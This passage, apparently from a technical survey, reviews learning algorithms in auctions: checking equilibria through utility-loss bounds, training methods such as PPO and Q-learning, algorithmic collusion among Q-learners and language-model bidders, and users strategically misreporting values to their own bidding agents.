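Bosshard and colleagues showed how to bound the loss at every possible value by checking only a grid of values. When the rivals' strategies are fixed and values are independent, a bidder with value v who makes a given bid expects v times its probability of winning, minus its expected payment. Neither the probability nor the payment depends on v, so the payoff from that bid is a straight line in v. The best-response payoff at each v is the highest of these lines, so it is convex. Between two grid values, it can't rise above the straight line joining the best-response payoffs at those values.

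If the trained strategy makes the same bid throughout that interval, its payoff is also a straight line. The gap between two straight lines is largest at one end, so checking both ends bounds the loss everywhere in between.

In the uniform example, suppose a bidder bids 0.4 for every value from 0.8 up to 0.9. That bid is optimal at 0.8. At 0.9 the bidder would earn 0.40, while the best bid would earn 0.405. The loss is therefore at most 0.005 anywhere in the interval, and halving the interval's width would cut this bound to a quarter.

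The argument works for any rule that picks winners and sets payments, and it extends to bidders who want several combinations of items. But it requires bounded, independent values and payoffs that are linear in value, which excludes risk-averse bidders. It also assumes that we know the best bid at each value on the grid. In practice, we have to search for that bid numerically using simulated auctions. Bosshard and colleagues therefore point out that anyone reporting an ε should also report the search settings.

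They tested the method on an auction of two items, with two bidders who each want one item and a third who wants both. There were 16 versions, all with known equilibria, and all 50 runs of each version reached an ε below 0.00001. A typical run took under two minutes. Their algorithm moves each strategy part of the way towards a best response and uses no reinforcement learning, but the check works for strategies from any source. In the eight versions where bidders' values were independent, the upper bound and the grid's lower bound became indistinguishable once the grid had 8,192 points. In the other eight, the values could be correlated, so the reported ε is only an estimate. Some bids still differed from the known equilibrium by as much as 0.0039, hundreds of times ε, as we should expect if the loss grows with the square of the error.

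The method in *Verifying Approximate Equilibrium in Auctions* (Pieroth, 2024) uses samples of values and bids to compare a strategy with a finite set of alternatives. Pieroth gives conditions under which the best of these alternatives earns nearly as much as the best strategy overall.

Auctions with several stages are harder to check, because a bidder's first bid can change what everyone does later. Pieroth and colleagues divide everything a bidder might have observed into cells, simulate every bid on a grid at each stage, and work backwards from the last stage to find the best plan. They prove that, in the limit of finer grids and more simulations, the estimate is at or above the true loss relative to any strategy whose bids vary smoothly with what the bidder has seen. An estimate from a particular grid can still be too low. The proof also assumes that payoffs change continuously with bids,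 which is false in an ordinary auction, where a tiny increase can win the item. The support for using the method on auctions therefore comes from tests such as the one with zero true loss.

Two-stage games took about two minutes to check, and a four-stage game took about five hours. No method is likely to be fast in every auction. Pieroth and colleagues cite a 2014 proof by Cai and Papadimitriou that checking even an approximate equilibrium can be NP-hard when bidders have continuous strategies and private information.

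### The jump between losing and winning

The same discontinuity causes trouble during training. A program that trains a neural network usually calculates derivatives, which measure how a small change in each output would have changed the result, and adjusts the network accordingly. In a single simulated auction, this method gives the wrong answer. Suppose a bidder with value 0.8 bids 0.3. If the rival bid 0.35, a slightly higher bid still loses, so the derivative is zero. If the rival bid 0.2, a slightly higher bid wins the same item at a higher price, so the derivative is −1. The derivative is never positive in any sampled auction, so the network learns to bid zero.

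The derivative of the expected payoff includes the gain from auctions that a slightly higher bid would win. For a bidder with value 0.8 facing a rival who bids half its value, the expected payoff from bidding b is 2b(0.8 − b). Its derivative at b = 0.3 is 0.4, so the bidder should bid more. Averaging the derivatives from individual auctions gives −0.6 instead. The difference of 1.0 comes from auctions in which the small increase would have turned a loss into a win. These are a tiny share of all auctions, but winning each one is worth 0.5 to the bidder.

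Evolution strategies avoid the problem by comparing payoffs. The program makes random changes to the network's parameters, runs many auctions with each altered version, and moves the parameters towards the versions that earned more. In the example, a bid of 0.35 earns 0.315 on average and a bid of 0.25 earns 0.275. Dividing the 0.04 difference in earnings by the 0.1 difference in bids gives the correct slope of 0.4.

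Another solution is to make the bids random. In REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, the network outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve, and the program draws a bid from it. Training then makes bids that earned well more likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) refines this by limiting how far the policy can move in one update. Both methods need only the payoffs of the bids the program has tried. Learners that choose bids from a grid also avoid the problem, because they adjust the probability of each bid rather than the bid itself.

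### Auctions with a known equilibrium

Bichler and four co-authors introduced neural pseudogradient ascent in 2021. It combines evolution strategies with self-play: a neural network turns a bidder's value into a bid, and the networks improve by bidding against each other. Bichler and colleagues describe it as the first numerical method to compute Bayes-Nash equilibria in a wide variety of auctions, including some with several items and related values. It needs many parallel simulations on graphics processors. Training is not guaranteed to converge, or to reach an equilibrium if it does, so each result needs to be checked.

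Their own method, simultaneous online dual averaging, uses a table of probabilities instead of the network. It works much like multiplicative weights, but uses exact expected payoffs against the rivals' current strategies. Because the method computes the expected payoff of every entry, it can also calculate the exact utility loss within the grid.

The method finds the equilibria of standard symmetric auctions in seconds and, with independent private values, can handle dozens of bidders. Bichler and colleagues also tested it on all-pay auctions, contests and auctions for combinations of items. The learned strategies came close to the equilibrium where a formula for it existed. Other gradient methods gave very similar results, so its success does not seem to depend on one update rule. The main limitation is the size of the table. With 64 levels for each value and each bid, one item requires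 about 4,000 entries, but separate values and bids for two items require nearly 17 million.

Pieroth and colleagues returned to neural networks to study auctions with several stages. In their simplest case, a seller auctions identical items one after another, each bidder wants only one, and there is one more bidder than items. With two items, three bidders and first-price rules, the equilibrium is to bid a third of one's value in the first auction and half in the second. Bids are lower in the first auction because its losers get another chance. The table shows results for PPO, averaged over ten runs. The distance is the root-mean-square difference from the equilibrium bids.

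| Pricing rule | Items | Distance from equilibrium bids | Estimated utility loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | 1 | 0.0047 | 0.0003 |
| First-price | 2 | 0.0054 | 0.0003 |
| First-price | 4 | 0.0056 | −0.0016 |
| Second-price | 1 | 0.0063 | 0.0000 |
| Second-price | 2 | 0.0068 | 0.0020 |
| Second-price | 4 | 0.0072 | 0.0039 |

A bidder's expected equilibrium payoff in these auctions is between 1/6 and 1/3, so the largest estimated loss is about 1.2% of the payoff. This evidence is strong because the bids are both close to the known equilibrium and hard to improve on.

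The evidence is weaker where no formula for the equilibrium exists. In one contest, four bidders compete in pairs under all-pay rules, and the two winners then meet in a final. With independent values, the PPO bids were within about 0.003 of the known equilibrium. When the values were related and the finalists learned each other's estimates, the estimated loss rose to 0.017 for PPO and 0.033 for REINFORCE.

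Pieroth and colleagues also studied price competition in which one firm sets its price first and a second firm responds. When the firms' costs were related, the first firm earned less than 0.001. In one version, its estimated utility loss was 0.006 with REINFORCE and 0.019 with PPO. Both losses are several times what the first firm earned, though they are small next to the second firm's large profit. The estimates are noisy, so they do not prove that the first firm was playing badly, but they show that a loss close to zero can still be large relative to the payoff.

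### All-pay auctions and the bidder that gives up

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Auctions* (2025), Craizer, Hermann and Silva trained bidders with the MADDPG algorithm. Each bidder has one network that chooses its bid and another, the critic, that predicts the bidder's payoff from everybody's values and bids. The bidding network learns from the critic's derivatives. Because the critic is a smooth function, it replaces the jump in payoff between losing and winning with a gradual change.

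Each learned bid was compared with the best bid against the other bidders, found by exhaustive search. In first-price auctions, the average difference grew from 0.034 with two bidders to 0.087 with seven. In second-price auctions, it grew from 0.024 to 0.111, and the largest difference for any one of the seven bidders was 0.206.

These errors in bids are a poor measure of utility loss when there are many bidders. If seven bidders are truthful, one with a value of 0.3 wins less than once in a thousand auctions, so almost any low bid earns it about the same. The search also used only 200 values per bidder, too few to identify the best bid reliably in such cases. The poor results with seven bidders may therefore look worse than they are.

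The failure in the all-pay auctions was more serious. With three bidders, training sometimes ended with one always bidding zero and the other two bidding v²/2, the equilibrium for a two-bidder auction. This outcome is not an equilibrium with three bidders, although Craizer and colleagues call it a local equilibrium. The two active bidders never bid more than 1/2, so the inactive one could win for certain by bidding 1/2 whenever its value is higher than that. It would gain 1/8 on average, more than the 1/12 that each bidder earns in the symmetric three-bidder equilibrium.

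One possible reason training gets stuck there is that a network gains nothing on average by raising all its bids by the same small amount. If the third bidder bids b at value v, its expected payoff is b(2v − 1), which is positive for high values and negative for low ones, so the network has to learn to raise only its bids for high values. The comparison with exhaustive search did detect the problem, since the largest average error for any bidder was 0.257 in these runs and 0.107 in the runs where all three bidders competed.

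### A rule change in a spectrum auction

The clock-auction study by d'Eon and colleagues is a better test of whether learning can help an auction designer, because nobody knew the equilibrium in advance. Two bidders compete for one full radio licence and four partial ones, each with 60% of the full licence's bandwidth. The simulation begins partway through the auction. Each bidder has been asking for three partial licences, which has pushed their price from $7 million to $7.72 million each, while the full licence still costs $12 million. Each bidder can now try to drop two partial licences and take the full one instead.

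If both try this at once, the auctioneer can't accept every request. The bidders are bidding for six partial licences between them and only four are for sale, so they can drop only two without leaving some unsold. Under the existing rule, the auctioneer picks a bidder at random and processes all its requests first, so one bidder switches and the other stays where it was. The alternative rule puts the four requests in random order and processes them one licence at a time. Two times out of three, each bidder then drops one partial licence, which doesn't free enough bidding rights for the full licence, so both end up with less than they wanted.

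A real spectrum auction can last dozens of rounds and has too many possible histories to analyse, so the researchers simplified it, but some simplifications changed the result. When bidders knew each other's values, auctions often ended in a single round. When the researchers set a maximum length and penalised everyone for reaching it, weak bidders learned to threaten to bid until the limit unless a stronger rival gave up an item. The final model instead barred bidders from making requests that were certain to be worse for them than leaving the auction.

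Bidders with no chance of winning posed another problem, because they are indifferent between many actions, some of which raise their rivals' prices. d'Eon and colleagues added a small penalty during training for requests that were unprofitable at current prices, and removed it before checking the results. When training one of the two algorithms, they also made opponents act at random 1% of the time so that bidders would not rely on perfect coordination.

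That algorithm was Monte Carlo counterfactual regret minimisation, a method from poker research that keeps a separate record of regret for every situation a bidder can face. The other was PPO. The researchers converted each trained strategy into one that always takes its most likely action. This made the game small enough for them to compute every bidder's exact best response, and so the true utility loss rather than a bound. Of 1,000 runs with two bidders, 904 ended in an exact equilibrium of the simplified game. The researchers discarded 24 runs in which the bidders' losses added up to more than 0.1.

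When each bidder had at least three possible sets of values, processing one licence at a time could lead to longer auctions, higher revenue and lower welfare. Bidders learned never to switch at the same moment, and prices rose while they waited. When each bidder had only one possible set of values, they could predict each other and avoid switching at the same moment under either rule, so the difference disappeared.

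With a third bidder and a fifth partial licence, the effect reversed, and the existing rule produced longer auctions with more revenue and higher welfare. These results therefore don't show that either rule is better in general. The evidence is also less certain here, because the researchers could compute exact losses for only 46 of the 100 regret-minimisation runs. All 46 were close to equilibrium, with total losses of at most 0.03. PPO failed almost completely at this size. In nearly all of the 37 PPO runs they could check, total losses exceeded 3, and in most of them they exceeded 10.

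### Markets of language-model agents

In October 2026, Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied learned bidding to a different kind of market. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, they divide a task among agents built on language models. An agent buys the unfinished task in an auction, does some work on it and auctions it to the next agent. Its profit is the price it receives, minus the price it paid and the cost of running the model. The language models do not learn. Each agent has a small separate network that estimates what the task is worth to it and sets the fraction of that value to bid.

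The team compared four ways of learning this fraction under first-price rules. In a simulated translation market with two competitors for each step, only PPO and mirror descent kept the market working. With four competitors, all four methods did. With one buyer at each step, the market collapsed because a buyer without competition bids almost nothing, so the agent before it can't cover its costs.

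In a second market, where agents answered questions by searching different collections of documents, mirror descent completed 73.4% of tasks and PPO completed 40.0%. Gemp and colleagues attribute PPO's failure to comparing each bid's profit with a running average of past profits. Profits fall as competition increases, so a higher bid that wins earns less than the old average. PPO therefore lowers its bids when higher ones are needed. PPO did better on mathematics problems, where an auction among agents reached 74.8% accuracy, compared with 72.6% for a language model directing the same kind of work.

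High task success does not show that the agents are bidding optimally. Mirror descent lowers the fraction after each win and raises it after each loss. If the steps are small, the fraction stops drifting when the agent wins about half the time, whether or not that maximises its profit. If two such bidders in the uniform example bid the same fraction of their values, each wins half the time whatever the fraction is, so the rule does not move them towards the equilibrium fraction of one half. The rule makes more sense when rivals' bids are predictable, because it then keeps the agent's bid close to the lowest winning bid. Measuring utility loss would show how well this works in the market itself, but the main results are about success rates, costs and profits.

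The agents also consider only the current transaction. Gemp and colleagues leave collusion and malicious bidding to future work. Their experiments with second-price rules do not test whether agents learn to bid truthfully, because the program required the agents to bid their estimated value.

### Which equilibrium the learners find

Many of the successes above come from auctions with symmetric bidders and one known equilibrium. In the standard first-price auction, a learner that settles on strategies with no profitable deviation has found the only equilibrium. Such tests show that learning can converge, which Bichler and colleagues have since proved for bidders who share one strategy. They can't show which equilibrium learning would reach if there were several.

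Training all bidders with one shared network also hides any asymmetric equilibria. Pieroth and colleagues instead gave each of three bidders its own network in a two-stage second-price auction. Both REINFORCE and PPO then consistently reached an asymmetric outcome. In the first stage, two bidders bid more than they would in the symmetric equilibrium, and the third bid less. No bidder could gain more than an estimated 0.0009 by deviating. The bidders earned about 0.247 each, almost the same as the 0.25 expected in the symmetric equilibrium, so the asymmetry was hard to detect from payoffs alone. Under first-price rules, bidders with separate networks still reached the symmetric equilibrium.

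The same algorithm can also learn different strategies in different runs. In one version of the price-competition game with related costs, the first firm's prices varied between about 2.2 and 3.7, depending on the random numbers used in training. Pieroth and colleagues take this as evidence of several equilibria. The variation could also mean that the firm had little reason to prefer one price to another, since it earned almost nothing at any of them.

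d'Eon and colleagues advise researchers to report the whole range of equilibria they find, without giving more weight to those that appear most often, because the frequencies depend on the choice of algorithm. This is sensible advice for a designer who uses learning as a solver. To predict a market where bidders really do run that algorithm, however, the frequencies would be useful information.

The choice of settings is another source of selection. Before their main experiments, d'Eon and colleagues tried 60 configurations of PPO and kept the one that performed best. Many of the configurations frequently produced strategies far from equilibrium. Companies in a live market cannot discard failures in this way. Some may also use Q-learning, which has settled on bids well below the equilibrium in some simulated first-price auctions.

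## Collusion among learning bidders

Whether Q-learners that settle on low bids are colluding depends on the definition. Under the broad definition in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), learning algorithms collude if they produce less competitive prices than the one-shot equilibrium and nobody designed them to do so. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, also require that a punishment make deviating unprofitable and that a third party, here the seller, be worse off than in the one-shot equilibrium.

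The definition of collusion affects the remedy. If threats keep bids low, a seller might hide the bids so that nobody can detect a deviation, but hiding information could make the problem worse if the cause is learning errors.

### Punishment, error and one-shot equilibria

Suppose two bidders both value the item at 1 and can bid 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 0.95 under first-price rules. Both bid 0.05, and each would respond to any higher bid by bidding 0.95 forever. Sticking to 0.05 earns 0.475 per round on average. Bidding 0.10 earns 0.90 once and then 0.025 per round. If γ is the discount factor, the weight a bidder gives to the next round relative to the current one, the low bids hold when

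0.475 ≥ 0.90(1 − γ) + 0.025γ,

which requires γ to be at least 0.49. Here punishment sustains low revenue, and neither bidder is making a mistake.

Learning errors can also produce bids that look collusive. For example, two bidders might both keep bidding 0.25 because each underestimates what a bid of 0.30 would earn, even though the rival would not retaliate. Their errors can also be correlated, since each bidder's exploration changes the payoffs from which the other learns.

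Low revenue can also be an equilibrium of the one-shot game, as when one bidder in a second-price auction always bids 1 and the other always bids 0. (A low-revenue coarse correlated equilibrium needs no threats either.)

A researcher can tell these cases apart by freezing the learned strategies and looking for profitable deviations. If no bidder can gain by deviating in a single round, the bids are a one-shot equilibrium. If a bidder can gain, the researcher can then compute that bidder's best plan over all future rounds, with the rival responding according to its frozen strategy. If the rival's response makes every deviation unprofitable, punishment is sustaining the low bids. If some deviation is still profitable, the bidder is making an error.

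Sivachandran and Paleja suggest a simpler check that compares an agent's behaviour after its rival cooperates with its behaviour after its rival deviates. If the two are the same, the agent is not punishing deviation. But a difference does not prove that punishment works, because the agent may react the same way to harmless changes.

An outsider who sees only market data can instead estimate swap regret. In *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) treat low swap regret as a standard for non-collusive learning. This standard suits first-price auctions with fixed values, where low swap regret keeps the price near the second-highest value. Both punishment and error produce high swap regret, so high regret alone does not show which occurred.

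### Q-learners under two pricing rules

Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, simulated two Q-learners with the values and bids above. Each learner keeps one entry Q(b) for each bid b and no record of past bids. After bidding b and receiving payoff r, it updates only that entry:

Q(b) ← (1 − α)Q(b) + α[r + γ · max Q],

with α = 0.05 and γ = 0.99. The chance of a random bid, instead of the one with the highest entry, starts at 2.5% and shrinks over time. All entries start above any total the bidder could actually earn, which encourages it to try every bid.

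Banchio and Skrzypacz ran 1,000 simulations of each auction format, with a million auctions in each simulation. Under second-price rules, both bidders ended up bidding 0.95, the equilibrium bid. Under first-price rules, the average price was only 0.24, and it varied widely between simulations.

In a one-shot equilibrium both bidders bid 0.90 or 0.95, so these low bids are not an equilibrium. A frozen learner without memory cannot respond to a deviation, so they are not punishment in the strict sense either. The theory of repeated games also does not explain the gap between the formats. The threat described above needs a γ of at least 0.49 in the first-price auction and 0.51 in the second-price auction. The second-price auction is much more vulnerable if bidders take turns to win. The bidder whose turn it is bids 0.95, the other bids 0.05, and a γ of 0.03 is enough to sustain the arrangement.

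### How bids return to a low level

Banchio and Skrzypacz explain the result by how bidders leave a low bid and later return to it. If both bid 0.30, each earns 0.35 per round on average, so its entry for 0.30 approaches 0.35/(1 − 0.99) = 35.

1. Bidder 1 tries 0.35, wins every round and earns 0.65. Its entry for 0.35 overtakes its entry for 0.30, and it switches.
2. Bidder 2 now always loses. Its entry for 0.30 falls until it tries other bids.
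3. Bidder 2 eventually reaches 0.35 too. Each bidder now earns 0.325 per round, and the entries for 0.35 drift towards 32.5.
4. Bidder 1's entry for 0.30 still dates from when both bidders bid 0.30. Once its entry for 0.35 falls below this old estimate, it goes back.
5. If bidder 2 goes back at about the same time, both earn 0.35 again, which seems to confirm the old estimate.

A second-price auction gives the winner no incentive to keep its bid close to the other bid. If bidder 2 bids 0.30, bidder 1 pays 0.30 whether it bids 0.35 or 0.80, so its bid may be far above 0.30 when bidder 2 catches up. In a first-price auction, bidder 1 learns to outbid bidder 2 by a single step, so their bids are still low when they meet again.

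This account is an intuition from simulations, not a proof, but Banchio and Skrzypacz tested it against several alternatives. One was that learners simply find dominant strategies more easily. To test this, Banchio and Skrzypacz made the winner pay a weighted average of its own bid and the second-highest bid, which removes the dominant strategy. Bidders still competed fully when nearly all the weight was on the second-highest bid, and low bids became more common only gradually as the weight on the winner's own bid increased. Restricting exploration to neighbouring bids barely changed the results. Starting both bidders at 0.40 didn't create lasting collusion in the second-price auction, but adding an artificial pull towards lower bids did.

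The mechanism also helps explain why the price was 0.24 rather than 0.05. During early exploration, a bid of 0.05 almost never wins, so the bidders rarely discover that sharing the item at that price is profitable. When the researchers added negative bids, which let bidders sit out, more runs ended at the lowest positive bid. A reserve price of 0.20 set a minimum price but had a similar side effect, because the unusable bids below it helped the bidders coordinate near that minimum.

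### Telling bidders the lowest winning bid

When Google moved its display-advertising auctions to first-price rules in 2019, it began telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won. Banchio and Skrzypacz gave their Q-learners the same information and let them update their estimate for every possible bid after each auction, using the payoff that bid would have earned. Bids then rose to about 0.90.

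This feedback corrects the old estimate in step 4. After both bidders move to 0.35, each learns that 0.30 would have lost, so its entry for 0.30 falls. The update rule also shows why patience stops mattering. Every entry now receives the same term γ · max Q, which cancels when we compare two bids. If D is the difference between the entries for b and b′, then

D ← (1 − α)D + α[r(b) − r(b′)].

The learner therefore ranks bids by their recent immediate payoffs, even with γ = 0.99.

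The remedy works only if the bidding software uses the information in this way. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that programs with memory could use it to monitor each other and take turns winning. Withholding information also has a drawback, as we saw. Hartline and colleagues prove that, for any no-swap-regret algorithm and a broad class of opponents, there are games in which the history of play keeps providing information that a player can use to earn more. A regulation that banned all such information would therefore also ban learning that leads to competitive outcomes. They construct these games for the proof and do not show that the same happens in every auction.

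### Starting values and slow learning

*Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner, 2023), the main critique of the auction result, reproduced the low bids but found that they depend on the learning algorithm's settings. Bids rose close to equilibrium when the discount factor γ was 0.25 instead of 0.99. With a constant exploration rate, bidders whose Q-table entries started at 100 kept returning to low prices, while those whose entries started at zero converged to the equilibrium.

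A likely reason is that high entries make low bids more stable. Two bidders who keep bidding 0.30 sustain entries of 35, while two who keep bidding 0.95 sustain entries of only 2.5. Entries that fall from 100 reach 35 before 2.5, while entries that rise from zero reach 2.5 first.

Mixing algorithms also weakened collusion. A Q-learner facing Exp3, a version of multiplicative weights that uses only the payoff of its own bid, reached the equilibrium, though slowly. Most other combinations also reached it, except for some Q-learners paired with ε-greedy or UCB1, an algorithm that favours bids it has tried less often. When values were random, three Exp3 bidders learned the Bayes-Nash equilibrium over ten million rounds. Bichler and colleagues conclude that collusion is the exception among bidding algorithms.

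*Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) also casts doubt on a general advantage for second-price auctions. With tabular Q-learners and constant values, the auction format had a negligible average effect on revenue. Second-price auctions earned more than first-price auctions when bidders used contextual bandits, which use information about the current auction, but less when they used pacing algorithms.

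Another objection is that bids stay low only because the learners stop exploring too soon. Banchio and Skrzypacz answered it by keeping exploration at 0.1% for 100 million auctions. The first-price bids never settled, but they mostly moved among low levels. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, likewise found that cooperation can dominate under constant exploration in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where agents remember one round. So low bids do not require exploration to end, but this does not answer the objection about starting values.

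The timing of updates also affects collusion. In a pricing game, *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) found hardly any collusion among memoryless Q-learners when they rarely changed their prices at the same time. This fits the explanation above, in which both bidders have to return to the low bid together.

### Looking for punishment

Q-learners that remember past prices could learn to punish price cuts. In 2020 Calvano and colleagues reported that when one such pricing agent cut its price, the other lowered its own, and both prices then recovered. They later distinguished this genuine collusion from spurious collusion, in which optimistic starting values cause the high prices. By that standard, the low bids of Banchio and Skrzypacz's memoryless learners look like spurious collusion.

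Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, tested whether punishment sustains collusion by training 1,024 pairs of algorithms in a pricing game and freezing their strategies. A forced price cut made the rival lower its price in 1,013 pairs, but a forced increase towards the monopoly price had the same effect in 960. In 914 pairs, play returned to a single pattern from every possible starting point, so a recovery after a price cut is weak evidence of punishment.

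The profit test is stronger evidence. A one-round price cut lost money in 92% of pairs, as the punishment theory predicts. But the best multi-round plan against the rival's frozen strategy raised profit by 17.5% on average. In all but one pair, at least one agent had a profitable deviation. High prices persisted because the agents had not found these deviations.

Pairing agents from different training runs removed 80% of the price increase. Each agent had apparently learned to coordinate with one partner, not a general collusive strategy. Both results come from pricing, and nobody has done an equally thorough audit for auctions. They also weaken the case for Sivachandran and Paleja's remedy, which penalises agents for reacting differently to cooperation and deviation. The penalty reduced collusion in their simulations, but its guarantee covers only collusion sustained by punishment.

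### Learners that avoid dominated bids

In *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, Nisan and Zerah (2026) prove that domination-avoiding learners cannot sustain high prices in that kind of market. An action is δ-dominated up to round t if some alternative would have earned strictly more in all but at most a fraction δ of those rounds. A learner is domination-avoiding if, for every ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that it eventually plays δ-dominated actions in at most a fraction ε of rounds, whatever its opponents do.

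Domination-avoiding algorithms include fictitious play, mean-based learners, no-swap-regret learners, and multiplicative weights with a learning rate that shrinks like 1/√t, which need not be mean-based. Low external regret alone does not make an algorithm domination-avoiding. A learner that remembers a finite number of situations is still domination-avoiding if it runs a separate domination-avoiding algorithm for each one.

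Nisan and Zerah prove that in any finite game where all players are domination-avoiding, the share of rounds in which players use an iteratively dominated action tends to zero. These are the actions removed by repeatedly deleting every action that is strictly worse than another single action, whatever remaining actions the opponents choose. In a pricing game between two identical sellers, where demand responds smoothly to price, this procedure removes every price more than two grid steps from the competitive one, so domination-avoiding sellers cannot collude there.

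The first-price auction is different because every losing bid earns zero. Suppose two bidders value the item at 10 and can bid from 0 to 9. A bid of 1 does not strictly dominate a bid of 0, because both lose to a rival bid of 5. Only a bid of 9 earns something against every rival bid, but against a rival bid of 0 it earns 1, while a bid of 0 ties and earns 5 on average. No bid strictly dominates another, so the elimination never starts.

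When the bidders' values are 10 and 7 and the weaker bidder bids at most 6, elimination removes only the stronger bidder's bids of 8 and 9, because a bid of 7 always wins for less. Elimination therefore sets an upper limit on the price but no lower limit.

Domination-avoiding bidders can in fact keep the price near zero. Let both bidders with value 10 bid 0 in nineteen rounds out of twenty and 5 in the twentieth. We can check whether any alternative dominates a bid of 0:

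- Bids from 1 to 4 do no better in the twentieth round, when they also lose to 5.
- Bids of 5 or more do no better in the other nineteen, when they earn at most 5 and a tie at 0 also earns 5 on average.

The bid of 5 passes the same check because it earns more than every lower bid in the twentieth round and more than every higher bid in the other nineteen. The definition therefore allows this schedule, although the average price is only 0.25. As in Kolumbus and Nisan's construction, each agent can follow the schedule while its rival does and switch to multiplicative weights if the rival departs from it.

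These agents have high external regret, because always bidding 1 would earn about 8.6 per round instead of 4.9. Requiring low regret would rule out this schedule but not the earlier four-bid example, in which the seller receives 46% of the item's value. Each of those four bids does at least as well as any alternative in a quarter of the rounds, so none of them is dominated.

Competitive prices in first-price auctions therefore need stronger assumptions, such as those behind the earlier results for mean-based and no-swap-regret learners.

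Q-learners that value future rewards fall outside the class of domination-avoiding learners because they may accept a lower payoff now to reach a more profitable situation later. In a pricing game, for example, an agent may avoid a profitable price cut because it has learned that low prices follow. Nisan and Zerah point out that memory alone is not the cause, since domination-avoiding learners can have memory too. Banchio and Skrzypacz's bidders have no memory, yet their outdated estimates keep them at a dominated bid. If both stay at 0.25, each earns 0.375 per round on average, although either could have earned 0.70 every round by bidding 0.30.

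### Language-model bidders

Fish and colleagues tested language models in the same kind of auction. Two GPT-4 bidders with equal, constant values bid against each other for 300 rounds under first-price rules. Each saw its last 100 results, including the lowest bid that would have won, which is the information that made the Q-learners compete.

The outcome depended on one sentence in the instructions. Each bidder's average profit was 11.5% of the item's value when that sentence said that lower bids mean lower payments, and 0.6% when it said that higher bids are more likely to win. The bidders' profits and the seller's revenue add up to the item's value, so the seller received about 77% of it in the first case and 99% in the second.

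The auction experiment had only 12 runs for each prompt, and GPT-4 is now an old model. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated their pricing experiment, but not the auction experiment, with GPT-5.2. Its average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92.

Another experiment tested what caused the high prices in the pricing game. The models write plans for later rounds, and replacing these with sentences about avoiding price wars raised prices by about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting the rival lowered prices by a similar amount. Expected retaliation therefore seems to affect pricing to some extent. The auction bidders were not tested this way, and the sentence about lower payments may have led them to bid less without any concern about retaliation.

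Mixing different kinds of algorithm can disrupt coordination between language models. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that two patient DeepSeek-R1 sellers charged 22% more than the competitive price. When one such seller faced a Q-learner instead, the increase was 2% if the Q-learner had stopped learning and 8% if it was still learning. When a larger language model was paired with a smaller one, the increase was still 21%, because the smaller model followed the larger one's prices.

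Other studies also suggest that using a mix of language models is weak protection against collusion. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) found that mixing models did not reliably disrupt it. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) studied markets in which language models act as both buyers and sellers, and found that groups of sellers that used different models were not always less prone to collude.

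## Whether users should tell their own bidding agent the truth

Users of bidding agents can weaken competition without changing the learning algorithm. An advertiser usually tells its agent its budget or what a click is worth to it, and the agent places the bids. Even when the auction itself is truthful, the advertiser may gain by reporting a false value or budget to the agent.

### The game between users

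Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, treat the reports as moves in a game of their own. User i has a true value sᵢ and reports pᵢ to its agent. The agents then play T rounds, each learning as if its user's report were true. The user's payoff is the average over these rounds, calculated with the true value:

Uᵢ = (1/T) Σₜ uᵢ(sᵢ, a(t)),

where a(t) lists all the agents' actions in round t. The game between users is manipulation-free if truthful reports are a Nash equilibrium.

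A user can gain by lying to their own bidding agent even when the agent has low regret. Regret does not measure how rivals respond to the agent, and a false report lets the user exploit that response.

A market with two firms shows how. Each firm's agent chooses a quantity, the price is 1 minus the total quantity, and each unit costs 1/2 to make. With truthful reports, no-regret agents end up producing 1/6 each, and each firm earns a profit of 1/36. If firm 1 instead reports a cost of 3/8, its agent produces 1/4, the rival's agent cuts back to 1/8, and firm 1's profit rises to 1/32. Firm 1 now produces too much given the rival's quantity, but it gains more from the rival's cutback than it loses this way. If both firms manipulate their agents, they end up reporting 2/5 and earning 1/50 each, less than if both had told the truth.

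### Second-price auctions

Kolumbus and Nisan show that users also have reasons to lie to their agents in the second-price auction, where bidding truthfully is a dominant strategy. Suppose two agents use multiplicative weights with the same learning rate, and neither bids above its user's report. Agent 1's user reports v, and agent 2's user reports a lower value, w. In the long run, agent 1 spreads its bids evenly between w and v, while agent 2 keeps using every bid from 0 to w, with higher bids at least as likely as lower ones. Agent 1 therefore always wins and pays less than w on average. In a simulation with reports of 1 and 0.5, the average price was about 0.27.

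The proof tracks the feedback each agent receives. No bid earns agent 2 more than w does, so the probability that it bids w never falls below its initial level. If bids are multiples of 0.01 and w = 0.5, agent 2 bids 0.5 on average at least once every 51 rounds. In those rounds, agent 1 would profit from any bid above 0.5 and lose with any bid below it. The weights on agent 1's low bids therefore shrink geometrically, and it soon stops making them.

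After that, neither agent learns anything more. Agent 1 wins at the same price with every bid above 0.5, so it has no reason to prefer one to another. Agent 2 earns zero whatever it bids. It leans slightly towards high bids only because they sometimes won in the early rounds, so the price is 0.27 instead of 0.25.

If a user with a true value of 0.4 tells the truth while a rival reports 0.5, the user's agent almost always loses. If the user reports 1 instead, the agent wins at an average price of 0.27, for a profit of about 0.13 per round, and the item goes to the user who values it less.

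A higher report lowers the price further, because agent 1 gives up its low bids sooner and agent 2 has less time to learn. With a very high report, the average price approaches half of the rival's report, so outbidding the rival's agent is worthwhile if the rival's report is less than about twice the user's own value. In an equilibrium between users, one reports the highest value the system accepts, and the other can report anything up to a maximum that is less than twice the first user's true value. Kolumbus and Nisan see no natural way to choose among these equilibria, so they cannot predict the seller's revenue.

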